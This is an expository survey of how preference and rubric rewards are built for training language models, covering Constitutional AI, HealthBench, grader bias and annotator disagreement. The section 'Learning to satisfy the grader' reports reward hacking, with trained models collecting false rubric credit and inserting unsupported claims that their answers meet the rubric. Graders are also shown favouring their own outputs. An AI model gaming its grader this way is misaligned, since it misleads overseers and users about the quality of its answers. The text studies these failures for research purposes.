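Suppose two answers score 9 and 4 for citing sources, and 8 and 6 overall. The ratio is 5/5, or 1, and the pair passes. If they instead score 8 and 6 for citing sources, and 9 and 4 overall, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so the pair fails, since most of the difference in quality seems to come from something else. But passing does not prove that the criterion caused the difference. In the first pair, the winner might also be clearer, which might account for its whole two-point overall lead.

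The checks made a large difference. On a Chinese legal benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.3 before training, 33.4 after training on random pairs of the generated answers, and 47.9 after training on pairs that passed both checks. For general tasks, training on 20,000 selected pairs gave better results than training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, with scores of 35.0 against 32.3 on a test of following precise instructions and 74.5 against 59.0 on creative writing. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. They also used a single model to give both kinds of score, so its biases could affect both checks.

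These general pairs still relied partly on human labelling, because the researchers had extracted the criteria from the HelpSteer3 comparisons. The legal criteria came straight from about 2,000 provisions in public statutes. Judging also took a lot of computation. The medical dataset needed 5.38 million calls to the judging model to produce 2,000 pairs, or about 2,700 calls per pair. At the estimated prices, this still cost less than a dollar per pair, whereas each of WebGPT's comparisons had taken a person about ten minutes.

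## Can a model judge responses against written principles or rubrics?

Many methods for building preference pairs need a language model to judge whether an answer follows a written criterion. Anthropic tested this in 2022, when it trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harmlessness. Models now judge far better, so the results are outdated, but later methods still build on the procedure.

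### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution. They began with a model they had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking.

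They ran this cycle of critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised replies, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their replies about equally well without writing a critique first.

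In the next stage, a model replaces the annotator who compares replies. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a harmful prompt, and another model reads the conversation, one principle, and the replies, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers rescale the probabilities that this second model gives to the answers "A" and "B" so that they add up to one. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B.

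With such a label, the usual loss for a preference pair becomes:

loss = −0.75 × log P(A preferred) − 0.25 × log P(B preferred)

The loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 75%, which means scoring A 1.1 points above B. A label that only named A as the winner would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels. When they had the judging model reason step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the ideal gap to at most 0.4 points. Without this limit, the trained assistants gave more extreme replies.

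Before relying on AI judgements, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of replies for which the researchers had decided which reply was better. Large models, especially when they reasoned step by step, did nearly as well as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The team trained the final reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

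Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, assistants trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human harmlessness labels. But the comparison was tilted toward AI feedback, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive refusals, which the older human labels had rewarded. New human labels collected under the same instructions might have closed part of the gap.

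### Criteria for a single question

A judge can compare the harmfulness of replies in any conversation, but whether a medical answer is complete depends on what the patient asked. Developers therefore increasingly use rubrics written for one prompt. A well-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, which covers 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it.

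Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The score is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user forgot to take last night's warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks in the morning what to do. The first four criteria and both answers in this example are invented.

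| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises skipping the missed dose and taking the next at the usual time | 8 | Met | – |
| Advises noting the missed dose and telling the clinic | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent help | 4 | – | Met |
| Asks whether the user has missed other doses | 3 | – | Met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | – | Met |
| **Score** | | **13/20 = 65%** | **4/20 = 20%** |

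The denominator leaves out the negative criterion, so a perfect answer scores 100% and a bad one can score below zero. A bare refusal would score 0%, lower than answer B, even though B could cause serious bleeding.

The separate criteria also show where answers fall short. Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Their accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them.

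Developers often train on such scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the group contains answers A and B, a refusal, and the reply "Take two tonight", which scores −40%. The average is about 11%, so training makes answer B more likely. Even the heaviest penalty on HealthBench's scale, −10, would not prevent this. A penalty of −16 would, as would a separate rule that rejects any answer with dangerous advice.

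Some developers also give points for avoiding a fault and divide by the total of all points, counting negative points as positive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which would give answer A 75% and answer B 43%. These scores are higher, but training with GRPO is the same because GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the difference.

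### Who writes the criteria?

Having physicians write criteria for every training prompt is too expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead. Given each question and a reference answer, it wrote criteria and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, GPT-4o-mini used these criteria to grade answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. In one version, it judged each criterion separately, and the score was a weighted sum of those judgments. In another, it read all the criteria together and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

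The researchers compared several rewards by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table use the single score.

| Reward during training (2025) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
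| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria helped, but a reference answer alone helped nearly as much. Combining them gave the best result, and model-written criteria then worked about as well as the physicians' own. GPT-4o-mini also graded the medical tests in the main experiments, so some of the gain on those tests may reflect that grader's biases. Grader bias less easily explains the gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

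Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models struggle to anticipate which mistakes an answer will contain. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way around this problem, which is to collect answers of varying quality first and then have a model list the ways they could fail. Each possible failure becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The team made checklists for 130,000 real requests to chatbots.

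A large Qwen model scored each answer 25 times on every item, and the team averaged the scores. Where possible, a program also checked the item, for example by counting commas, which language models do poorly. The team used the weighted scores to build preference pairs, kept the 40% whose answers differed most on at least one item, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them.

| Source of the preference pairs (2025) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
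|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| The same judge without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard tests general requests. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five of the study's benchmarks, though Skywork did better on general requests. Comparing the same judge with and without a checklist is the most informative, because nothing else differed. The judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and gibberish in several languages when it had no checklist, but gave them 95 and 0 when it had one.

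The checklist scores were worse than Skywork's at picking the better answer on RewardBench, especially for safety, where they were right 71.4% of the time and Skywork's were right 93.0% of the time. A reward that trains a model well can therefore do poorly on a standard test of reward models. The team warns that checklists are no substitute for safety training. Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end processors.

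Criteria can also come from published research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read scientific papers and extract a research goal and ten features of a good plan. They trained a model to write plans without seeing the criteria, using grades from a frozen copy of the same model that could see them. The copy could give useful grades because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan.

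In this study, machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria. But some criteria describe the original researchers' solution rather than what any good solution needs. In one published example, the goal is to improve the documentation that models read before using software tools. One criterion requires trial and error like that of a person learning a tool, so a sound plan that used another method would fail it.

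### Criteria that change

A fixed list of criteria can become less useful as a model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer affects which answers score above the average. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed the criteria while training a model to search for sources and write long research reports.

Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. At each training step, GPT-4.1 compares several of the trained model's reports and adds criteria for strengths or faults that the list doesn't cover. For example, if some reports copy whole passages to make their citations look accurate, a new negative criterion can penalize the copying. The system then drops any added criterion on which all reports get the same score and, of the rest, keeps those whose scores vary most. This reduces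 the amount of grading, but a criterion's scores can vary a lot without the criterion being important, so the permanent criteria are still needed.

The model has 8 billion parameters and first learned from examples written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8 and its score on a test of scientific literature reviews from 72.3 to 88.3. Its average on four benchmarks was 65.6, compared with 50.0 for the leading earlier open model of its kind and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Changing the criteria may not explain all of these gains, because the reward also had separate parts for citations, searching and format. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly revises criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require.

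The right criteria for judging emotional support can change within one conversation. Someone in distress may first want comfort, then help in understanding what happened, and only later advice. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn. The model divides a total weight of 1 among understanding the user, responding to their feelings and helping them move forward, and writes detailed criteria for each.

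The rubric writer first learned from 1,500 example rubrics. The researchers then collected 2,800 pairs of replies, had three people judge each pair, and rewarded the rubric writer when its criteria scored the preferred reply higher. A second reward encouraged it to give the most weight to the main kind of support in the preferred reply. The researchers then used its rubrics to train the model that talks to users.

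| Judge of the EMPA empathy test (2026) | Best earlier method | With changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

All three judges scored the new method highest, but their scores for it varied widely. A smaller DeepSeek model had graded replies during training, so the trained model may have learned to write replies that DeepSeek models rate highly. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini also gave the method a high score.

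### How reliable is the grader?

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader against physicians' judgments of whether responses met particular criteria. It used macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", because simple agreement can mislead when most responses meet a criterion. If 90 of 100 do, a grader that always answers "met" agrees with the physicians 90% of the time. Its F1 score is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

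Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians' judgements, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another's. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for the open model Gemma 4 31B, at 0.698 compared with 0.672 for physicians. These graders are about as reliable as one more physician. But that is a modest standard when physicians often disagree, and a grader can exceed it just by agreeing with the majority more often than an individual physician does. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, uses a firmer standard by comparing graders with adjudicated labels.

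The physicians' labels in this check also cover only "consensus" criteria, not those written for a single conversation, on which Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1. The difference between the two graders varied with the type of criterion, so *MeditronFO* could not correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not directly comparable.

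Graders can also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. In a programming test, GPT-5 did this about 20 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models. It still judged 97% of the tests correctly, but its errors mostly favoured its own code.

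Pombal and colleagues found that judges' bias toward their own answers could shift a model's HealthBench score by up to 10 points. The bias was stronger on negative criteria, and stronger on subjects such as communication than on accuracy. Not every judge had it, and Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than others'. A majority vote among five judges from different developers reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias was much worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they assessed separate criteria.

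A rubric does not remove a model's bias toward its own answers when it still has to rank whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. With or without a rubric, every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models ranked that same answer, by 1.22 places on average. Because the comparison was between rankings of the same answer, a model could not appear biased just by writing better answers.

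This matters for methods like that of Goel and colleagues, in which a copy of the model supplies the reward. A grader that favors its own style may reward that style regardless of the criteria. The human experts' preference for the trained model's plans is therefore better evidence of their quality than the grader's scores.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Studies that compare graders with physicians use ordinary responses, but during training the model keeps adapting to whatever the grader accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect by training a Qwen model with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria for the model's answers to medical questions, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

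The researchers examined each criterion that the grader newly marked as met during training, and counted the credit as false if all three panel models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, false credit rose from 39% to 65% of new credit in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. Training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, eventually hurt the model's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

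Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, an answer met only part of a criterion, such as an answer about warfarin that says to note the missed dose but doesn't mention telling the clinic. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general warning to "watch how you feel" instead of a list of urgent symptoms. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind.

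A model's answer can also include an unsupported claim that it is good. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. To measure how much these claims affected the scores, the researchers had a language model regrade the responses that contained them, requiring it to quote supporting text and give no credit for such a claim alone. After 600 steps, all eight responses had full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones for those prompts.

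In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit. At each step they randomly removed some of the criteria, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They removed the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, which kept those answers' scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded test answers every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

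| Training (2026) | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half removed each time | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In both subjects, stopping training when the stronger grader's score peaked would have worked better than dropping criteria and training to the end. Finding that peak requires occasional use of an expensive grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They measured how much less likely the model was to write rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

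*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak criteria before training starts. Its method can be combined with dropout, which only affects how training uses the criteria.

### What a list leaves out

Even a perfect grader cannot reward a quality that is missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem in the medical model they had trained with the stronger grader. The panel compared its answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

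| Quality, judged without the rubric (1–7) | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become longer and made more claims, including more false ones. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts that an answer about warfarin needs, but not every way it might ramble or mislead. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults.

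The evidence does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline, because the researchers did not retrain the model with more balanced rubrics. The judges without a rubric were also language models, not patients or doctors. But answers also grew longer during training in the study of research plans, because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion. Goel and colleagues did not limit how long their model could reason but penalized plans over a fixed length, and human experts preferred the results. This suggests that limiting length can prevent some of the damage.

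Early on, the checklist team's model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The team added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring a direct response without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone. This item is a general principle, like those in Anthropic's constitution, used alongside the detailed criteria. But Gunjal and colleagues found that general criteria alone, applied as a fixed list to every prompt, did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because they missed what the particular question needed.

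Their single score from 1 to 10 is another way to let the grader consider qualities the criteria don't list. The grader can mark down an answer for being tedious, for example, while a sum of points would reflect tedium only if someone had written a criterion for it. But a single score doesn't show developers how much each criterion counted.

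## How far do annotators agree, and whose judgement do they record?

People who label preference pairs also disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did. For ordinary requests, the best-known agreement figures still come from OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. In a screening test, candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank responses much as the researchers did, and write careful answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

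The annotators who passed the screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that agreement did not depend on the screening.

### What 73% agreement means

Two annotators who choose between responses A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time. InstructGPT's training annotators disagreed 27.4% of the time, which is a little over half of what chance would produce. On the scale used for Sparrow's rules, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement comes to 1 − 27.4/50, or about 0.45. The unscreened group reaches about 0.55. (Both figures assume that nobody recorded a tie.)

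The agreement expected by chance depends on the question. Two annotators who each mark 90% of replies as safe at random will agree on 82% of them, so raw agreement of 82% on one question can be worse than 73% on another.

Disagreement also limits how well a reward model can do, because the model gives a response the same score whoever is judging. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% when Ouyang and colleagues tested them on annotators left out of the training data. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to new annotators, although these had passed the same screening test as the others.

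The highest score a reward model could reach depends on how the disagreements are spread. Here are two ways annotators could agree 72.6% of the time.

| How annotators divide | Agreement | Best possible reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 45% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Split 83.6% to 16.4% on every pair | 72.6% | 83.6% |

If annotators are evenly split on about half the pairs, a reward model that scores 72.4% can barely improve, but if a small minority dissents on every pair, the model could still gain 11 points. A developer needs several judgements of each pair to find out which case is closer to the truth, but Ouyang and colleagues collected only one for most pairs to save money.

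### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a user wants help with a condolence note to a Jewish colleague. Response A is a short, plain note. Response B says that the user is praying for the family, and ends by suggesting that the user send flowers. Most annotators choose A, but four choose B:

- Ana stopped reading before she reached the flowers.
- Ben's instructions do not tell him whether an extra suggestion is helpful or padding.
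- Chloe does not know that flowers are not customary at Jewish funerals.
- Dev finds prayers comforting and thinks the plain note is cold.

All four record the same label, but each needs a different remedy. A developer could catch Ana by asking about the end of each response, and settle Ben's doubt by adding a sentence to the guidelines. Chloe needs a fact, which the guidelines can supply if their author foresaw the case. Otherwise, she needs time to look it up, or the developer needs an annotator who already knows it.

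An instruction to prefer secular wording would make Dev choose A, and agreement would rise, but he and users who share his view would still prefer B. When agreement improves after a guideline is revised, the new text may have made the question clearer, or it may have led some annotators to choose against their own judgement. Either or both could explain why Sparrow's annotators agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general.

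*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how annotators read, because a label alone does not show whether they were careless. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurred, and annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Agreement among annotators was low (alpha = 0.25), and their choices matched Anthropic's original labels 59% of the time, not far above chance.

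Annotators often skipped the ends of responses, especially of the one they rejected. Those who agreed had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed, so skimming does not seem to have caused much of the disagreement. In 54% of cases annotators reread something, most often the response they later chose, and rereading was more common among those who agreed. People who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, as did slow readers, which suggests doubt more than carelessness. Blurring the text may have changed how people read.

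In one case, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. An annotator spent a long time on the remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the response that contained it over one that suggested teriyaki or Cajun seasoning. The annotator had clearly noticed the remark, but mouse movements cannot show whether they found it funny or misunderstood the task.

### Reasons for a choice, and general values

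Asking annotators to explain their preferences can help show what they judged. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses ask for clarification. One was more detailed, but the annotator preferred it because the other asked the user to rephrase the problem in English, which the annotator found dismissive.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) quotes this exchange and compares the reasons in HelpSteer2 with general statements from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For that dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, before they chatted with any models, how an AI should behave. The table shows how often words related to each theme appeared.

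| Theme | Reasons for particular choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Only directness was more common in the reasons for particular choices. Bell and colleagues attribute this to what annotators see. A model that already behaves well gives them little reason to complain about discrimination, and few everyday prompts involve danger. One PRISM participant put privacy and misleading content first, but an annotator comparing two recipes has no reason to mention privacy.

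Some of the difference may come from the questions. Nvidia asked its annotators to rate qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, while the PRISM survey asked about an AI's "characteristics, personality traits or features", which invites remarks about tone. The two groups were also made up of different people. But PRISM also had the same participants rate how much they valued qualities such as factuality in general, and later how much each had mattered in a particular choice. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated.

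Bell and colleagues used language models to turn this material into two sets of ten principles. The first set came from annotators' choices alone, and the second came half from their reasons and half from the general statements. Of 51 people who compared the two sets, 41 preferred the second for their own use. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the two sets scored about equally, so the preference was mainly due to what each set covered as a whole.

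The researchers then trained a small Mistral model on each set and tested both on 100 hostile prompts. By their own count, the model trained on principles from choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other. A developer who derives principles only from everyday choices may therefore miss the ones that matter in rare, dangerous cases.

### Who took part, and what they could choose

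Ouyang and colleagues described their annotators as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also pointed out that their own instructions and the customers who wrote the prompts had shaped the data. Two later projects recruited far more people and recorded who they were.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject on which people around them disagree. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without being told what a good answer was.

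Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should be aligned with their values, which they gave an average rating of 54. Their preferences among models also varied by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

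The researchers also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, the average American did at least as well, but non-white participants did worse, which the average alone doesn't show.

US participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when its answer was among the four shown, though chance would give 25%. The models dated from 2023 and had been told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings are a poor guide to long answers from current models.

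People can only record preferences among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using a YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. The responses differed in how traditional or secular they were and in whether they put security or self-expression first.

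Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate model for each country would still not satisfy everyone. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences. The survey may overstate how much these values matter to people, because the responses were made to differ and the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the fourth response, an ordinary answer from Llama.

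On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer. Annotators comparing answers from a set without one can agree even if they share no values, because every option reflects the same values. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to start to distinguish an even split from a small dissenting minority. The typical annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six for PRISM, so researchers can also check whether someone's unusual choices are consistent.

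### What reward models keep from these choices

A diverse dataset does not guarantee that a reward model learns equally well from everyone in it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping parts of PRISM, and did the same with the balanced, English part of Community Alignment. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 of the models but not the other five. If the models trained on a pair give the annotator's choice a probability of 90% and the others give it 60%, the 30-point difference measures how far the pair was memorized.

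The models memorized mainly easy pairs, in which annotators strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize the difficult, controversial ones. In PRISM, the models also learned to recognize which chatbot had written a response and used this as a clue to its quality.

In Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. These people's English and topics were not noticeably different from the others', but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment round meant to include more people like them. A reward model can therefore fit the choices of people added to make a dataset more representative and still predict poorly what similar people would choose.

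### When the public chooses the principles

Developers can also ask the public for principles directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this with 1,002 US adults. Participants cast 38,252 votes on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not fulfil.

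Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 86.6% support overall but scores 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the threshold at about 0.72, so the second statement would be included, although slightly fewer people support it.

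*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller group, but only because the software identified it as a group. If 5% of the members of each group strongly object to a rule and everyone else agrees, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social categories and did as well as the second on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the first model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

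OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the company worked out principles from the public's judgements of responses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with them about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

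The 80% figure partly reflects how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec. OpenAI had also trained the model on human preference data, so its judgements may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document. Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, but did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. In 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as a form of public feedback it was investing in.

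Participants in Anthropic's project decided which general rules to include, while OpenAI's participants supplied evidence that the company used to make its decision. Given what Bell and colleagues found, the two methods probably also bring out different concerns. People who propose rules can raise dangers they have never seen a chatbot cause, and people who rank responses can object to a tone that nobody would have thought to write a rule about.

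### One standard or several?

A single standard is easier to publish, check and criticize, and people largely agree on some of what it should contain, such as accuracy. It can also protect people outside the conversation. Kirk and colleagues warn that users' preferences may harm them or others, and a model that adapted fully to each user would have to follow even the harmful ones.

Training on a single reward can nearly eliminate the responses that a minority of annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators want religious words of comfort after a death and 40% want secular ones. A reward model that fits their choices will score the religious response 0.41 points higher. If the answering model starts out equally likely to write either response, and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the optimally trained model will write the religious one 58 times as often. The 40% who prefer the secular response would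 then get it less than 2% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a model that suits everyone's preferences. They suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, and giving more weight to annotators from a minority when a text affects that minority most. But they noted that somebody has to decide which groups count, that people need a way to opt out, and that a model built for one group may still affect everyone else.

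A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping one standard for facts and for harm to others, and letting users choose the tone, level of detail and whether to include religious language. This works for the condolence note, where the advice about flowers should be right for everyone but the prayer can depend on the user. It is harder to apply to pseudoscience, where OpenAI found one of its gaps. Whether astrology can predict a career is a question of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should raise that question when a user only wants to know what Virgos are like.

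## What do preference labels reward that no principle asked for?

A preference label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in winning answers. Training an answering model on that reward then exaggerates the feature.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, the longer answer wins because it contains a fact that the shorter one leaves out. In the other 80, length makes no difference, so the longer answer wins half the time. A reward model that only counts words therefore predicts 60 of the 100 choices correctly without having learned to detect missing facts. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, even in the 80 pairs where length made no difference.

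Suppose a developer uses this reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, with lengths spread evenly between 100 and 300 words. The average answer has 200 words, but the longest of 16 has about 288. Annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time, but the reward model picks the longest answer every time. With reinforcement learning, the model being trained may even learn to write 500-word answers, longer than any the annotators saw.

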